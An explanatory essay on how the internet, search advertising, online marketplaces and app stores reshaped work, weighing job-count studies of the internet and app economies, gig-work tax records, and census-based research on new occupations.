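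Robert Benjamin went further in 1995, in an article with Rolf Wigand. *Electronic Markets and Virtual Value Chains on the Information Superhighway* warned that once the network reached people's homes, it might threaten all the intermediaries between manufacturer and consumer. In its example, removing wholesalers and retailers would cut the price of a high-quality shirt by almost 62 per cent. Bill Gates was more cautious in a book published the same year. According to Elon University, he expected some middlemen to find they no longer added value and others to adapt.

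Bailey and Bakos looked for early evidence in thirteen firms that traded electronically, using MIT business students' interviews with managers. In every type of market they studied, managers thought middlemen had become more important for checking people's identities and keeping communications secure. Managers in none of these markets thought middlemen had become more important for combining small orders into large ones. The sample was small, and the managers were judging their own industries, but the new roles seemed to outweigh the lost ones in most of the markets.

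Middlemen also have a reason to survive because they reduce the number of contacts needed for trade. If 1,000 buyers each contact 100 sellers, they make 100,000 contacts. If everyone deals with one middleman instead, 1,100 are enough. The internet made each contact cheaper, but it also brought many more buyers and sellers together, so a middleman could save more contacts.

### From too many pages to search advertising

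In mid-1993 there were fewer than 200 websites. Three years later there were more than 200,000, and people could no longer find what they wanted by following links. Yahoo, which two Stanford students started in 1994, sorted sites into categories by hand. Other companies wrote crawlers, programs that visit pages automatically and copy their words into an index, so users could search the text.

A search for a common word could now return thousands of pages, so their order mattered more than their number. Early search engines judged a page mainly by its own text, and site owners soon learned to repeat popular words. In 1998 two other Stanford students, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published a method that used the links between pages. It gives each page a score, which the page shares equally among the pages it links to. A page with a score of 6 and two links passes 3 to each, while a page with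 a score of 10 and a hundred links passes only 0.1 to each. A link from a high-scoring page with few other links therefore adds the most to a page's score, and it is harder to fake than a repeated word. Brin and Page founded Google that year to run a search engine that used this method.

A good ranking brought in users but no income. Also in 1998, a company called GoTo.com began to auction places in its results for each search term. The highest bidder came first, and paid only when someone clicked. Google began selling advertisements in 2000, separately from its ordinary results, and in 2002 it began to rank its pay-per-click advertisements by both the bid and how often people clicked on them. Suppose one shoe shop bids $1 a click and 2 in every 100 people who see its advertisement click, while another bids 60 cents and attracts 5 in 100. The first would bring Google up to $2 for every 100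 people and the second up to $3, so Google puts the second on top. Small firms could afford to advertise this way because they paid only for people who had shown an interest.

Site owners who did not want to pay for clicks tried to rise in the unpaid search results. Helping them became a paid job, search engine optimisation. A specialist finds out which phrases customers type, rewrites pages so that crawlers can read them, and persuades other sites to link to them. Some specialists bought links or built networks of sites to supply them. Google changed its ranking to defeat such tricks, which made more work for the specialists.

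Even Google's founders did not originally intend search to be used for advertising. In their 1998 paper describing Google, Brin and Page argued that a search engine funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users. Hiltz and Turoff correctly predicted in 1992 that people would need help finding information, but they imagined that human brokers would provide it. Software did most of that job, and people worked instead on getting websites found in searches.

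Advertisers in the United States spent a record $294.6 billion online in 2025, according to the *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), which PwC prepares for the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the industry's trade group. That figure covers all online advertising, not only search. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in $237.8 billion from advertising worldwide in 2023, including on YouTube, according to Deighton and Kornfeld's *Measuring the Digital Economy* (2025).

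### How strangers came to trade

Pierre Omidyar started the auction site that became eBay in September 1995. Anyone could offer an old camera for sale to the whole country, but the buyer usually had to mail the money first, without knowing whether the seller was honest.

Ratings dealt with part of this problem. From 1996 eBay let buyers and sellers give each other a positive, neutral or negative mark with a comment, and it showed each person's total beside their name. A seller with 500 good marks would lose future sales by cheating one buyer, so the marks gave sellers a reason to be honest. Others had the same idea in the 1990s. One suggestion on an Elon University page was for shopping sites to ask buyers to post a review to an "Internet Better Business Bureau".

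Payment was slower to improve. Many buyers sent cheques, and sellers waited for them to clear before shipping anything. PayPal's founders had begun with software for sending money between handheld computers. In 1999 they added a way to send it by email. Many eBay sellers began using it, which PayPal had not intended, and payments for eBay sales became its main business. A private seller could now accept a card payment from a stranger without opening a merchant account at a bank. eBay bought PayPal in 2002.

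Once strangers could trust and pay each other, some people began buying goods to resell, and selling online became a job. Amazon opened its site to outside sellers in 2000. Sellers then needed software to list their stock, warehouses to hold it and advertising to stand out, and other firms sold them all three. Amazon now sells them storage, delivery and advertising. Its revenue from services to outside sellers was $156 billion in its latest accounts, compared with $247 billion from its own online shops, according to Deighton and Kornfeld.

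Benjamin and Wigand were right that manufacturers would be able to reach consumers directly. But people who had never heard of a shirt maker still had to find its website and trust it. Many manufacturers chose to pay a marketplace for visibility and trust, so a new middleman took part of the saving expected from removing the old one.

### Webvan

Grocery delivery was among the most widely expected internet businesses, and its best-known company failed. Webvan began delivering around San Francisco in 1999 and went public that November. It ordered about $1 billion of automated warehouses for cities across the country before it knew how many customers it would have. Far too few orders came in to cover the cost, and the profit on a grocery order is too small to make up for idle machinery. Webvan went bankrupt in July 2001 and laid off about 2,000 people.

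Telecommunications companies made a similar mistake. They laid huge amounts of optical fibre in the 1990s, then struggled to earn as much from it as content companies earned from using it. The people who predicted in 1999 that home delivery of groceries would become a large business were right, but it took about two decades, longer than they expected.

### How many jobs depend on the internet?

Deighton and Kornfeld count 28.4 million American jobs that depended on the internet in 2024, up from 3 million in 2008. Only 11.2 million of the 2024 jobs are direct. To count the direct jobs, they listed several hundred large firms, took their employment from public filings where they could, and estimated how much of it depended on the internet. They then added smaller firms, internet staff in other companies, and self-employed people such as marketplace sellers.

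Some of the direct jobs were estimated from income rather than by counting people. Most people who post videos or other content earn little from it, so the study converted their earnings into full-time jobs. It took a figure of 1 million Americans who earn about $100,000 a year this way and divided their total income by the average wage of $66,622 to get 1.5 million jobs. The underlying figure came from the bank Goldman Sachs, which gave no method for it.

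The other 17.2 million jobs are indirect. They are at suppliers, at the shops, banks and schools that the direct workers use, and in public services that their taxes support. The study did not count these jobs but estimated them by multiplying the direct jobs by 1.54, a ratio used in earlier editions. It notes that another researcher used 0.5 for jobs connected with apps, which would give a total of 16.8 million direct and indirect jobs.

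The total includes workers whom other industries could also claim. Applying the same ratio to every industry would give about 410 million jobs in a country with 162 million workers. The total also doesn't subtract jobs that the internet removed. The estimate that the internet produces 18 per cent of US GDP isn't separate evidence, because the study calculated it from the number of jobs. When the study added up census figures for the industries that use the internet most, it found only 6.4 million direct jobs. It attributes the difference mainly to self-employed people, whom the census figures omit.

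The Interactive Advertising Bureau commissioned the study, and Amazon, Google and Meta helped pay for it. According to the study, none of them influenced the findings. However, all three have an interest in a high job count, which includes their own employees. The study counts all of Amazon's estimated 1.1 million American workers, although it leaves out the revenue from Amazon's physical shops.

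Very little of this work is in new job specialties. A driver who delivers parcels for an online shop has a job that depends on the internet, but people drove delivery vans long before it.

### Work that shrank

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 124,000 travel agents in 2000 and fewer than 75,000 in 2014. Reservation systems had helped agents in the 1980s because only agents had the terminals. The web gave travellers the same timetables and prices at home. Airlines also contributed to the decline by cutting agents' commissions from 1995, though online booking made it easier for airlines to do without agents.

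Newspapers lost more jobs. The bureau's figures show that newspaper publishers employed about 458,000 people in June 1990 and 183,000 in March 2016. Classified advertisements for jobs, cars and flats had paid for much of the reporting. American papers earned almost $20 billion from them in 2000 and less than $5 billion in 2012, according to the industry's association. Advertisers had moved to specialised sites and to Craigslist, which carried most notices free. People still placed advertisements, but the trade no longer needed clerks to take them by telephone or printers to set them. Over the same period, employment in internet publishing grew from about 30,000 to almost 200,000, which made up for less than two-thirds of the jobs newspapers lost.

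### Old jobs done differently

In *How the Internet Rewired Work*, Sigelman (2025) argues that the internet mainly changed work inside existing occupations. Most workers neither lost a job to it nor found an "internet job". Dental technicians replaced hand-made moulds with digital scans, and barbers began to take bookings online. Only 10 per cent of American workers, such as butchers and carpet installers, now make minimal use of the internet at work. A forecaster expected something like this in 1994, predicting that within a couple of years people would assume the small restaurant on the corner had an internet listing (Elon University).

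Sigelman argues that jobs vanished when they consisted mostly of one task and changed when they included many. Travel agents mostly made bookings and meter readers mostly read meters, so firms no longer needed them once software did that task. Accountants also plan audits and advise clients, among other things, so they did more of this work when software took over the bookkeeping. According to Sigelman, the internet first sped up single tasks, then changed how people divided work among themselves. It was only later that firms hired large numbers of people to run and protect the systems and to move the goods. The United States now has about 65,000 social-media managers and 200,000 information-security analysts.

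Sigelman says the largest gains came in warehouses and delivery, with hundreds of thousands of jobs that few people expected in 1998. Press had expected fewer warehouses. According to Elon University, Richard Civille, who ran a non-profit for community computing, wrote in 1995 that there would be no new jobs in warehouses where firms timed deliveries so well that they no longer needed to keep stock. Both underestimated how much work shoppers had been doing for free, though Press mentioned unpaid "last-mile delivery by housewives" and foresaw new delivery companies. An online shop has to pay people to take goods off the shelf and drive them to customers, who do this themselves when they go to a shop.

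Sigelman's argument is stronger than his evidence. His newspaper essay gives few sources for its figures, and the share of workers who use the internet is a poor measure of how much it changed their jobs, since a nurse who checks a rota online counts the same as one who treats patients by video. His explanation fits the travel agents and the accountants, and he expects AI to follow the same course because language models also take over tasks within larger jobs. AI will do so only if each job still includes some tasks that the software can't do, as was the case with the internet.

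## How did app stores become markets for work nobody had planned?

### A phone without outside apps

When Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007, every program on it came from Apple. Outside programmers could only make web apps, which are websites that look and behave like programs but run in the phone's browser. Apple argued in *iPhone to Support Third-Party Web 2.0 Applications* (2007) that web apps would add to what the phone could do without making it less reliable or secure. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, told developers that June that they didn't need a software development kit, the set of tools for writing programs that run directly on a device. AppleInsider's history of the App Store likens the developers' muted applause to a "golf clap".

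Web apps could place a phone call or show an address on a map, but at the time they could not read the phone's position. Developers kept asking for more. According to the biographer Walter Isaacson, Jobs resisted letting them write programs for the phone itself. AppleInsider notes that others in a position to know disagree, and say Apple had always planned for outside apps but did not want to release a development kit at launch. In October 2007 Jobs promised a kit and said he hoped for "hundreds of new applications".

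The App Store opened on 10 July 2008 with 500 apps. Apple (2008) had announced the terms in March. Developers paid $99 a year to join, set their own prices and kept 70 per cent of sales, while Apple paid the costs of card payments and web hosting. Apple had to approve every app, and iPhone owners could get other developers' apps only from its store.

Jobs's original plan for web apps would have given Apple less control over outside software than the store did, because developers would not have needed Apple's approval or had to give it a share of their sales. But the store made it much easier for small firms to reach phone users, since even a lone programmer could offer an app to every iPhone owner.

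### What Apple expected

Steve Jobs was the person best placed to forecast the App Store's size, and he underestimated it. "We didn't expect it to be this big," he told the *Wall Street Journal* on 7 August 2008, four weeks after the store opened, according to 9to5Mac's *Even Steve Jobs didn't realize how big the App Store would be*. Users had already downloaded 60 million apps. Apps had brought in about $30 million in the first month, or $360 million a year at that rate, and Jobs thought the store might one day be a billion-dollar market. By 2018 Apple had paid developers $100 billion.

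Apple also had a limited idea of what the store was for. Jobs compared it to iTunes, the online music shop that had made the iPod more useful, and he expected software to set the iPhone apart from other phones. The March announcement quoted ten companies on games, company email, medical reference and business records. In June, the apps shown on stage at Apple's developer conference included a Sega game and apps for eBay and the social network Loopt, according to BetaNews' *WWDC*. None of these companies talked about finding people paid work.

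Jobs told the *Journal* that a phone is always with its owner and that services based on location were "going to be huge". In the published extracts, he did not predict that strangers would use such services to hire one another. The 1995 forecast of an online "auction yard" for contract workers came closer to predicting this, though it did not involve phones.

### What a ride-hailing app needed

To order a ride, a passenger opens the app, which sends the phone's position to the company's computers. Drivers' phones also report their positions, so the computers can find a driver nearby and offer them the trip. If the driver accepts, the app directs them to the passenger and then to the destination. At the end the company calculates the fare, charges the passenger's card, keeps its share and credits the driver. Passenger and driver then rate each other.

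The driver no longer needs a radio dispatcher, a taximeter or a good memory for streets, because the phone and the company's software replace all three. Meal delivery works much the same way, with a restaurant as a third party. The table shows where each part came from.

| Part | What it made possible | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Finding the nearest driver and measuring the trip | The phone, with tools in Apple's developer kit |
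| A phone always to hand | Ordering from the street, and taking jobs at any time | Phone makers and mobile networks |
| Distribution | Getting the same app to drivers and passengers quickly | The app store |
| Stored payment | Charging the passenger and paying the driver without cash | The ride-hailing company and card firms |
| Ratings | A reason for strangers to treat each other well | The ride-hailing company |

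The store supplied only one of these five parts, distribution. Its one-click payment and customer reviews were for apps, not for rides or drivers. Online marketplaces such as eBay had already used ratings and stored payment details to let strangers trade with each other. Ride-hailing companies added location and applied the method to work that had to be done in a particular place within minutes.

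Distribution was still essential, because a ride-hailing service is useless until it has many users in one city. If the nearest driver is twenty minutes away, passengers give up, and drivers without passengers give up too. A company could advertise in a city and have drivers and passengers install its app the same day, without delivering any equipment.

Some of the phone features that ride-hailing relied on were not available in 2008. In 2009 Apple let apps send alerts when they were not open, and in 2010 it let them track the phone's location in the background. Uber began in San Francisco that year with licensed chauffeurs. In 2012 a rival, Lyft, let ordinary people carry passengers in their own cars, and Uber soon did the same. This opened the work to anyone with a suitable car and a clean record.

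Most platform work adds to old occupations, such as driving passengers and delivering meals, rather than creating new ones. Nobody at Apple had planned for people to start these jobs by downloading an app and stop by closing it. Writing the apps was new work, and the industry's economists set out to count it.

### Counting the "app economy"

In February 2012 the economist Michael Mandel estimated that apps had created 466,000 American jobs since 2007. TechNet (2012), a lobby group for technology executives, paid for the study. Mandel searched online job advertisements for ones asking for app skills, then added jobs he assumed went with them. According to Liedtke (2012), in *Looking for work?*, 311,000 of the jobs were at companies that made apps, and about half of these were in sales, administration and other non-technical work. The remaining 155,000 were at shops and other local businesses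 where the companies and their staff spent money. So only about a third of the 466,000 jobs involved building or looking after apps.

Mandel kept this ratio in later editions. In *U.S. App Economy Update*, Mandel (2017) assumed that each technical job brings one more job in the same firm and one in the wider economy. His total of 1.729 million jobs for December 2016 is therefore three times his estimate of roughly 576,000 technical jobs. He considered the ratio cautious, and pointed to a study estimating that each job in the car industry supported 3.7 others.

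He also had good reason to use advertisements, because official lists of occupations lag behind new work. "Web developer" entered the American classification only in 2010, though the White House had used the term on its website by 1995. But an advertisement that mentions iPhone skills does not prove that the job exists because of the iPhone. A bank that once hired a programmer for its website may now hire the same programmer for its app.

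Some of the measured growth may also have come from a change in method. The estimate rose from 752,000 in June 2013 to 1.66 million in December 2015, when Mandel revised his procedure so that he could apply it to other countries. The true number surely rose, but we can't tell from these estimates by how much.

In *U.S. App Economy Update, 2022*, Mandel and Shapiro (2022) put the number of app economy jobs at 2.564 million and said that the app economy had contributed about 20 per cent of American job growth since July 2008. They divided 2.564 million by the 13 million jobs that the whole economy had gained. The 13 million is net of jobs lost, but the app figure has nothing subtracted from it. If one industry adds 5 jobs, the others add 15, and 10 disappear elsewhere, the economy gains 10 jobs. By this method, the first industry contributed half of that growth, though it created only a quarter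 of the new jobs.

Estimates for different companies also overlap. In 2012 Apple said it had created or supported 514,000 American jobs, including 210,000 for apps on its own devices, according to New Geography's *Measuring the Impact of Apple and the App Economy*. Mandel objected to dividing jobs by platform. In a *New York Times* interview quoted in the Progressive Policy Institute's *As Boom Lures App Creators, Tough Part Is Making a Living* (2012), he pointed out that the same person may write an Apple app one day and an Android app the next.

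None of these estimates was designed to count drivers and couriers. Mandel's technical jobs are in computing, so they do not include drivers who find work through an app. The best-known figures for the app economy therefore leave out most of the work that its builders had not planned.

### How much of the $1.4 trillion is new trade?

Apple has also paid economists at the consultancy Analysis Group to estimate sales. *Apple's Global App Store Ecosystem and Its Growth, 2025* (Burley, Caminade and von Wartburg, 2026) puts worldwide sales through iPhone and iPad apps at $1.437 trillion in 2025, up from $513 billion in 2019.

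| What people bought through the apps | Sales in 2025, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| General retail goods | 673 |
| Travel | 165 |
| Food delivery and pickup | 120 |
| Groceries | 98 |
| Ride-hailing | 64 |
| Digital payments (fees only) | 16 |
| Digital goods and services, such as games and subscriptions | 149 |
| Advertising inside apps | 151 |

Physical goods and services, which make up the first six rows, came to about $1.1 trillion. To estimate this, Burley and colleagues took market totals from research firms, worked out the share that people bought through apps, and multiplied by the share of devices that run Apple's software. For example, if people in a country order $10 billion of meals online, 80 per cent of them through apps, and half the country's phones are iPhones, this method attributes $4 billion to Apple's devices.

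This may understate Apple's share, as Burley and colleagues point out, because iPhone owners tend to spend more than other people. But the method measures where people placed orders, not how much more they bought because of the store. A customer who buys a kettle in Amazon's app might otherwise have bought it on Amazon's website, on an Android phone or in a shop. Burley and colleagues call these sales "facilitated", which does not imply that the store caused them.

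How much of this trade is additional is a matter of judgement, because nobody has observed a world with smartphones but no app stores. The additional part is probably small for general retail and travel, which make up 58 per cent of the total and which people already bought online before 2008. Ride-hailing and food delivery are more likely to be additional, since both depend on the phone's location. Together they come to $184 billion, or 13 per cent of the total. Even that figure overstates new trade, because some passengers would have taken a taxi and some diners would have ordered by telephone.

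Apple benefits from a large total. Its *App Store ecosystem reaches record $1.4 trillion as developers continue to thrive* (2026) reports that developers paid Apple no commission on more than 90 per cent of the sales. Both figures are true on the study's definitions, but the total includes kettles and taxi rides, on which Apple doesn't charge commission. Counting them makes its charges on games and subscriptions look like a small part of the whole.

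### What the tax records show

Tax records give a much better count of the drivers and couriers. American companies must report to the tax authority what they pay independent contractors, people who work for them without being employees. In *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023*, Garin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) counted everyone who appeared in such a report from one of more than 90 platforms. They included only platforms that mainly arrange work, not sites where people sell or rent out goods. The count includes workers who don't declare the income themselves. By 2023 only about 55 per cent of platform workers reported self-employment on their own tax returns.

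The number of platform workers rose from 1.9 million in 2019 to 5.6 or 5.8 million in 2023 (the study gives both figures). Most of the rise came in the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic. Platforms gained about 1.2 million workers in 2020 and 1.9 million in 2021, and transport and delivery accounted for more than nine-tenths of the 2021 increase. Platforms that pay people for posting original content added about 150,000 workers in 2020. After 2021, the total grew slowly and did not fall when shops and restaurants reopened.

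Most of the growth in transport and delivery work seems to have been in delivery. By the city's own figures, Chicago had about 60 per cent fewer ride-hailing drivers in 2020 than in 2019, and in 2024 it still had 20 per cent fewer than in 2019. Delivery also spread to rural states where ride-hailing had hardly existed. People from the industries that lost the most work in the pandemic were the most likely to sign up, so for many the work replaced lost income.

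Most platform workers earned little from this work. Nearly all the growth was among people who took in less than $20,000 a year from the platforms, before paying for petrol, repairs and insurance. Before the pandemic, about 85 per cent of platform workers had a main job elsewhere and used the platforms for extra income. A count of platform workers is therefore not a count of full-time jobs. The figure of 5.6 million platform workers should not be compared directly with Mandel's estimate of 2.564 million posts at software companies, because it may include people who delivered meals for only a month.

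The tripling since 2019 may also be exaggerated. From 2017, some large ride-hailing companies reported only drivers who took in more than $20,000, while delivery companies generally reported everyone they paid at least $600. Someone who earned $8,000 driving passengers in 2019 might not appear in the records, but would appear after earning the same amount delivering groceries in 2021. Garin and colleagues estimate that nearly a million workers a year dropped out of the records in this way after 2016. The records don't show how many of them moved to delivery, but if a million were missing in 2019 and all had moved by 2023, the actual number of platform workers would have doubled instead of tripled.

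The number of people doing other contract work fell by about 11 per cent between 2018 and 2020 and had not recovered by 2023. The lasting losses were among people who made less than $15,000 a year from it, and they occurred in every industry. Contract workers of all kinds made up 11.2 per cent of the workforce in 2018, after a correction for the missing drivers, and 11.3 per cent in 2023, though the later figure may still miss some. Perhaps some people who used to find small jobs for themselves now find them through an app. Garin and colleagues do not test this, but their figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that apps simply added several million jobs.

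### The store owner's share

Apple's standard commission on $10 spent inside a game is $3, but it takes nothing when a passenger spends $10 on a ride. Burley and colleagues say this has been the policy since the store opened. Ride-hailing and delivery companies could therefore reach customers through the store almost free, while companies that sold something digital had to share their income with Apple or persuade customers to pay elsewhere.

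From the start, a few app sellers earned far more than the rest. Elmer-DeWitt (2008), in *Steve Jobs*, reported that developers earned $21 million in the first month and that about $9 million went to the ten best sellers. Apple could also remove apps. An early removal was I Am Rich, a $999.99 app that only displayed a picture of a ruby. In March 2026 Apple removed Anything, an app for building other apps by describing them to an AI, under its rules on what an app may do.

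Since 2021, developers who earn up to $1 million a year from Apple's App Store have been able to pay a commission of 15 per cent instead of 30. The rate on a subscription also drops to 15 per cent after its first year. Epic Games, which makes the game Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 after Apple removed the game for offering its own way to pay. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled for Apple on most of the case but ordered it to let developers direct customers to payment pages outside the store.

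Apple then charged a commission on those outside purchases that was only slightly below its usual one, and few developers added links. The judge found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed her and barred it from charging anything on those purchases. In December 2025 an appeals court agreed that Apple had disobeyed her but thought it should be allowed to charge a reasonable fee, according to MacRumors' *Epic Games Wins Reversal of Stay in App Store Fee Legal Battle* (2026). Apple proposed 15 per cent in August 2026, Koenig (2026) reported in *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. The US Supreme Court will hear arguments on 11 January 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Epic wants Apple punished for following letter but not spirit of the ruling* (2026).

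Since 2024, an EU law on large digital platforms has required Apple to allow other app stores on the iPhone. Apple's long dispute with the EU over app sales seemed to have ended by August 2026 (Lovejoy, 2026, *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU appears to finally be over*).

These cases decide how software companies and Apple divide the money from digital goods. They matter little to ride-hailing drivers, since Apple never took a share of the fare. Drivers' pay depends on the company, which usually sets the fare and its own cut, and on whether the law treats them as its employees.

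### Contractor or employee

Ride-hailing and delivery companies have generally classed their workers as independent contractors. Garin and colleagues explain that in the United States, laws on minimum wages, overtime and sick leave do not cover these contractors, who also do not pay into state unemployment insurance. Contractors must also work out their own taxes. The companies argue that workers choose their own hours and may work for a rival, often on the same evening. Workers who want employee status reply that the company sets the price, assigns the jobs and can shut them out of the app, much as an employer would.

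A California law that took effect in 2020 made it much harder to class workers as contractors. In response, ride-hailing and delivery companies spent about $200 million on a ballot measure, Proposition 22, which voters passed that November. It kept drivers as contractors but guaranteed them 120 per cent of the minimum wage, plus a payment for each mile, from when they accepted a job to when they finished it.

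That guarantee does not cover the time drivers spend waiting for jobs. Suppose the minimum wage is $15 an hour, and a driver is logged in for ten hours but spends only six on jobs. The driver is guaranteed six hours' pay at $18 an hour, or $108, before the mileage payment. An employee on the minimum wage would get $150 for the ten hours, without having to supply a car. The state's Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024.

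In 2021 the UK Supreme Court took the opposite view on waiting time. It upheld a finding that Uber's drivers were working whenever they were logged in, in their licensed area and ready to accept trips. It also ruled that they were "workers", a status between employee and self-employed that brings a minimum wage and paid holidays. In 2024 the EU adopted a directive under which platform workers count as employees if the facts show that the platform controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

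## How much of today's work is new, and what creates it?

Estimates of how many jobs depend on the internet or on apps include van drivers, shop assistants and bank staff, whose occupations are much older than either. To find out how much work is new, economists need a list of the jobs that existed at an earlier date. The US Census Bureau has kept such lists for its own staff for about a century.

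### Finding new jobs in the census index

The census asks people to describe their jobs in their own words. Coders look up each answer in an index of about 35,000 job titles, sorted into several hundred broader occupations. When coders repeatedly find a title that isn't in the index, they tell their managers, who decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. People did all these jobs earlier, but in very small numbers.

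The Census Bureau doesn't mark which job titles in its index are new, and some only look new because it has reworded an old one or dropped a gendered form such as "key boy". Autor and colleagues therefore extended a method that the economist Jeffrey Lin introduced in 2011. They compared each edition from 1940 to 2018 with the one before, using software to find near matches, and then checked the results by hand. They kept a title only if it added a specialised task, a tool or method, or a qualification. "Software applications developer" didn't count because "software developer" was already in the index.

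They also checked the dates against Google's collection of digitised books. The typical new title entered the index in the decade when its use in books peaked, or the decade before. New jobs therefore seem to enter the index around the time they become common.

The index does not show how many people hold each title. To estimate this, Autor and colleagues assumed that every title within an occupation has the same number of workers. If an occupation has 200 titles and 10 of them are new, they count 5 per cent of its workers as doing new work. By this method, about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 held titles added to the index since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production jobs.

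### Why "most" and "18 per cent" do not conflict

In their 2026 study, Autor and colleagues replaced the assumption of equal numbers with a direct count. They drew on confidential answers from 18.4 million workers to the Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey, for 2011 and 2014 to 2023. They used software to match each answer to the closest title in the same occupation, and counted a worker as doing new work only if that title was new and the match was good enough. By this count, 18.3 per cent of workers held jobs whose titles had entered the index since 1970.

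MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* (2026) reports both this figure and the earlier "six out of 10". They differ because they use different starting dates and ways of counting.

| New since | How Autor and colleagues estimated the number of workers | Share of workers in new work |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | From the proportion of titles that are new | About 60 per cent |
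| 1970 | From the proportion of titles that are new | 33 per cent |
| 1970 | From what workers wrote | 18 per cent |

Most of the gap comes from moving the start from 1940 to 1970. Airplane designer, a title that dates from 1950, counts as new work if the start is 1940 but not if it is 1970. The rest of the gap comes from assuming that all titles are equally common. In sales, 45 per cent of the titles are new since 1970, but only 7 per cent of workers gave an answer that matched one. The assumption therefore overstates new work in sales, but it is almost exactly right for technicians and understates new work in health services.

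The two findings are compatible, but the claim that most work is new since 1940 is less certain. Nobody has made a direct count from 1940, because the bureau changed its occupation codes so much between 1970 and 1980 that the economists could not match recent answers to older titles. If the first method exaggerated new work since 1940 as much as it did new work since 1970, the true share would be about a third. It probably exaggerated less, since titles from the 1950s have had much longer to attract workers. The direct count also understates new work, because it treats every doubtful match as old work.

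In 1950, by a direct count, 7.2 per cent of workers held job titles that had entered the index since 1930, or about 3.6 percentage points per decade. The recent figure of 18.3 per cent over five decades works out to about the same rate. Autor and colleagues warn against reading this as a steady rate, because workers take time to move into new jobs. Still, the comparison gives no sign that new work appeared faster in the decades of the personal computer and the internet than in the 1930s and 1940s.

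### What job titles miss

The index is a poor guide to jobs that disappear. The bureau seldom removes an old title, in case someone still reports it, so the economists could count new specialties but not lost ones. If a country lost as much old work as it gained in new work, the index would show only the gains.

Renamed jobs can be mistaken for new ones even after careful checking. In 2000 the bureau split "ironworker" into several titles, such as one for people who work with rebar, the steel bars inside concrete, and added a leftover title for ironworkers who fitted none of them. In their first study the economists counted leftover titles like this as new, because they were a sign that an occupation was branching out. In the second they counted them as old, because otherwise anyone who wrote only "ironworker" might have counted as doing new work.

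The index also shows only roughly when new work appeared. The bureau added few titles in its 1990 and 2010 editions, which Autor and colleagues attribute to its priorities at the time rather than a shortage of new jobs. The latest edition they use is from 2018, so their figures exclude specialties added later.

A count of titles also leaves out changes within a job, which Sigelman considers the internet's main effect on work. A driver who gets passengers through an app would probably still give "driver" as their job title.

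Finally, much new work has little to do with technology. "Tattooer" entered the index in 1950, "hypnotherapist" in 1980 and "drama therapist" in 2018, apparently because tastes and incomes had changed. To identify such jobs, the economists had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o classify about 28,000 new titles. It linked 55 per cent of them to technology, and its answers matched human judgement on 95 of the 100 titles checked.

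Technology-linked titles have fewer workers than their number suggests. Only a third of the people in new work between 2011 and 2023 held one, down from 46 per cent in 1950. That is about 6 per cent of all American workers, and because it includes fields as varied as wind turbines and databases, the share that came from the internet or app stores must be smaller still. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the economists counted unclear titles as not linked to technology and because technology can create jobs indirectly, as air travel does for conference planners. Even so, these data fall far short of showing that new networks created most of the new work since 1940.

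### From middle-paid jobs to high- and low-paid ones

Between 1940 and 1980, new job titles appeared in much the same occupations as existing jobs, and many were for factory and office work with middling pay. Secretarial and typing jobs, for example, quickly added both workers and new titles. After 1980 they added few titles, and their share of all jobs fell. New work then appeared mainly in well-paid professions such as software development, and to a lesser extent in low-paid services.

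The direct count confirms the move to better-paid work. Between 1950 and 2011 to 2023, the share of workers in new specialties who had production or clerical jobs fell from 42 to 18 per cent, while the share who were professionals or managers rose from 15 to 41 per cent. The share in lower-paid services grew less. Health, personal, cleaning and protective services together rose from 14.5 to 18.8 per cent, and all of that increase came from health services, which include jobs such as mental health aide.

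### What makes new specialties appear

To test whether technology creates new work, Autor and colleagues compared every US patent issued from 1920 to 2018 with occupations and kept the closest 15 per cent of matches in each decade. They counted one patent for securing data as augmentation for computer scientists and as automation for office machine operators.

Over a decade, an occupation with 10 per cent more augmentation patents than another gained new titles about 2 per cent faster. Automation patents made no reliable difference once the economists accounted for augmentation. This finding is more convincing because occupations with many patents of one kind usually had many of the other, so if inventors had simply favoured growing occupations, both kinds should have looked important.

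New titles and augmentation patents might still both follow demand, so the economists looked for changes in patenting that had started long before. They defined a breakthrough as a patent that differs from those before it but resembles those after it. Breakthroughs in a field tend to lead to more patents there about twenty years later, and their inventors could hardly have planned for the job market that far ahead. Where old breakthroughs had led to 10 per cent more augmentation patents, new titles appeared 2 to 3 per cent faster. Automation patents again had no clear effect. The test works better for the years after 1980 than for earlier years.

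Changes in demand also affect how much new work appears, even without an invention. From the early 1990s, Chinese imports took customers from many American manufacturers. The occupations most exposed to this competition gained new titles more slowly than similar ones, though they had not done so in the previous twenty years. Occupations that gained customers as the age of the population changed added new titles faster. These changes help explain new titles among housekeepers, waiters and practical nurses, while augmentation patents explain more of those among electrical engineers and systems analysts.

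Government spending can also create demand for new skills, as the American factories of the Second World War did. The 2026 study compared counties that received a factory worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not, leaving out those next to a factory county. There was no real difference between the two groups in 1940, but by 1950 the share of workers in new specialties was 0.35 percentage points higher in the factory counties, and about 0.6 points higher within manufacturing. People who had lived in these counties before the war were also more likely to be doing new work afterwards, so the increase did not come only from specialists moving in.

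The effect was real but small compared with the 7.2 per cent of workers nationally who were in new specialties. Between 85 and 90 per cent of the extra new work in the factory counties was linked to technology. Nationally, the share was only 46 per cent in 1950, although MIT's article applies the 85 to 90 per cent figure to all the new work of the 1940s.

### Why new work pays more, but not for ever

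Workers in new specialties earned about 17 per cent more than others from 2011 to 2023, mostly because they were more likely to be in well-paid occupations. Among people of similar age and education in the same occupation, industry and county, the gap was 1.8 per cent. This adjusted gap was 3.8 per cent for technology-linked new work and 1.0 per cent for other new work.

Newer specialties paid better than older ones. The table gives the premium over comparable workers in jobs that existed by 1970.

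| When the title entered the index | Technology-linked | Other new work | All new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2018 | 9.1 per cent | 3.0 per cent | 4.7 per cent |
| 1980 to 2000 | 3.9 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
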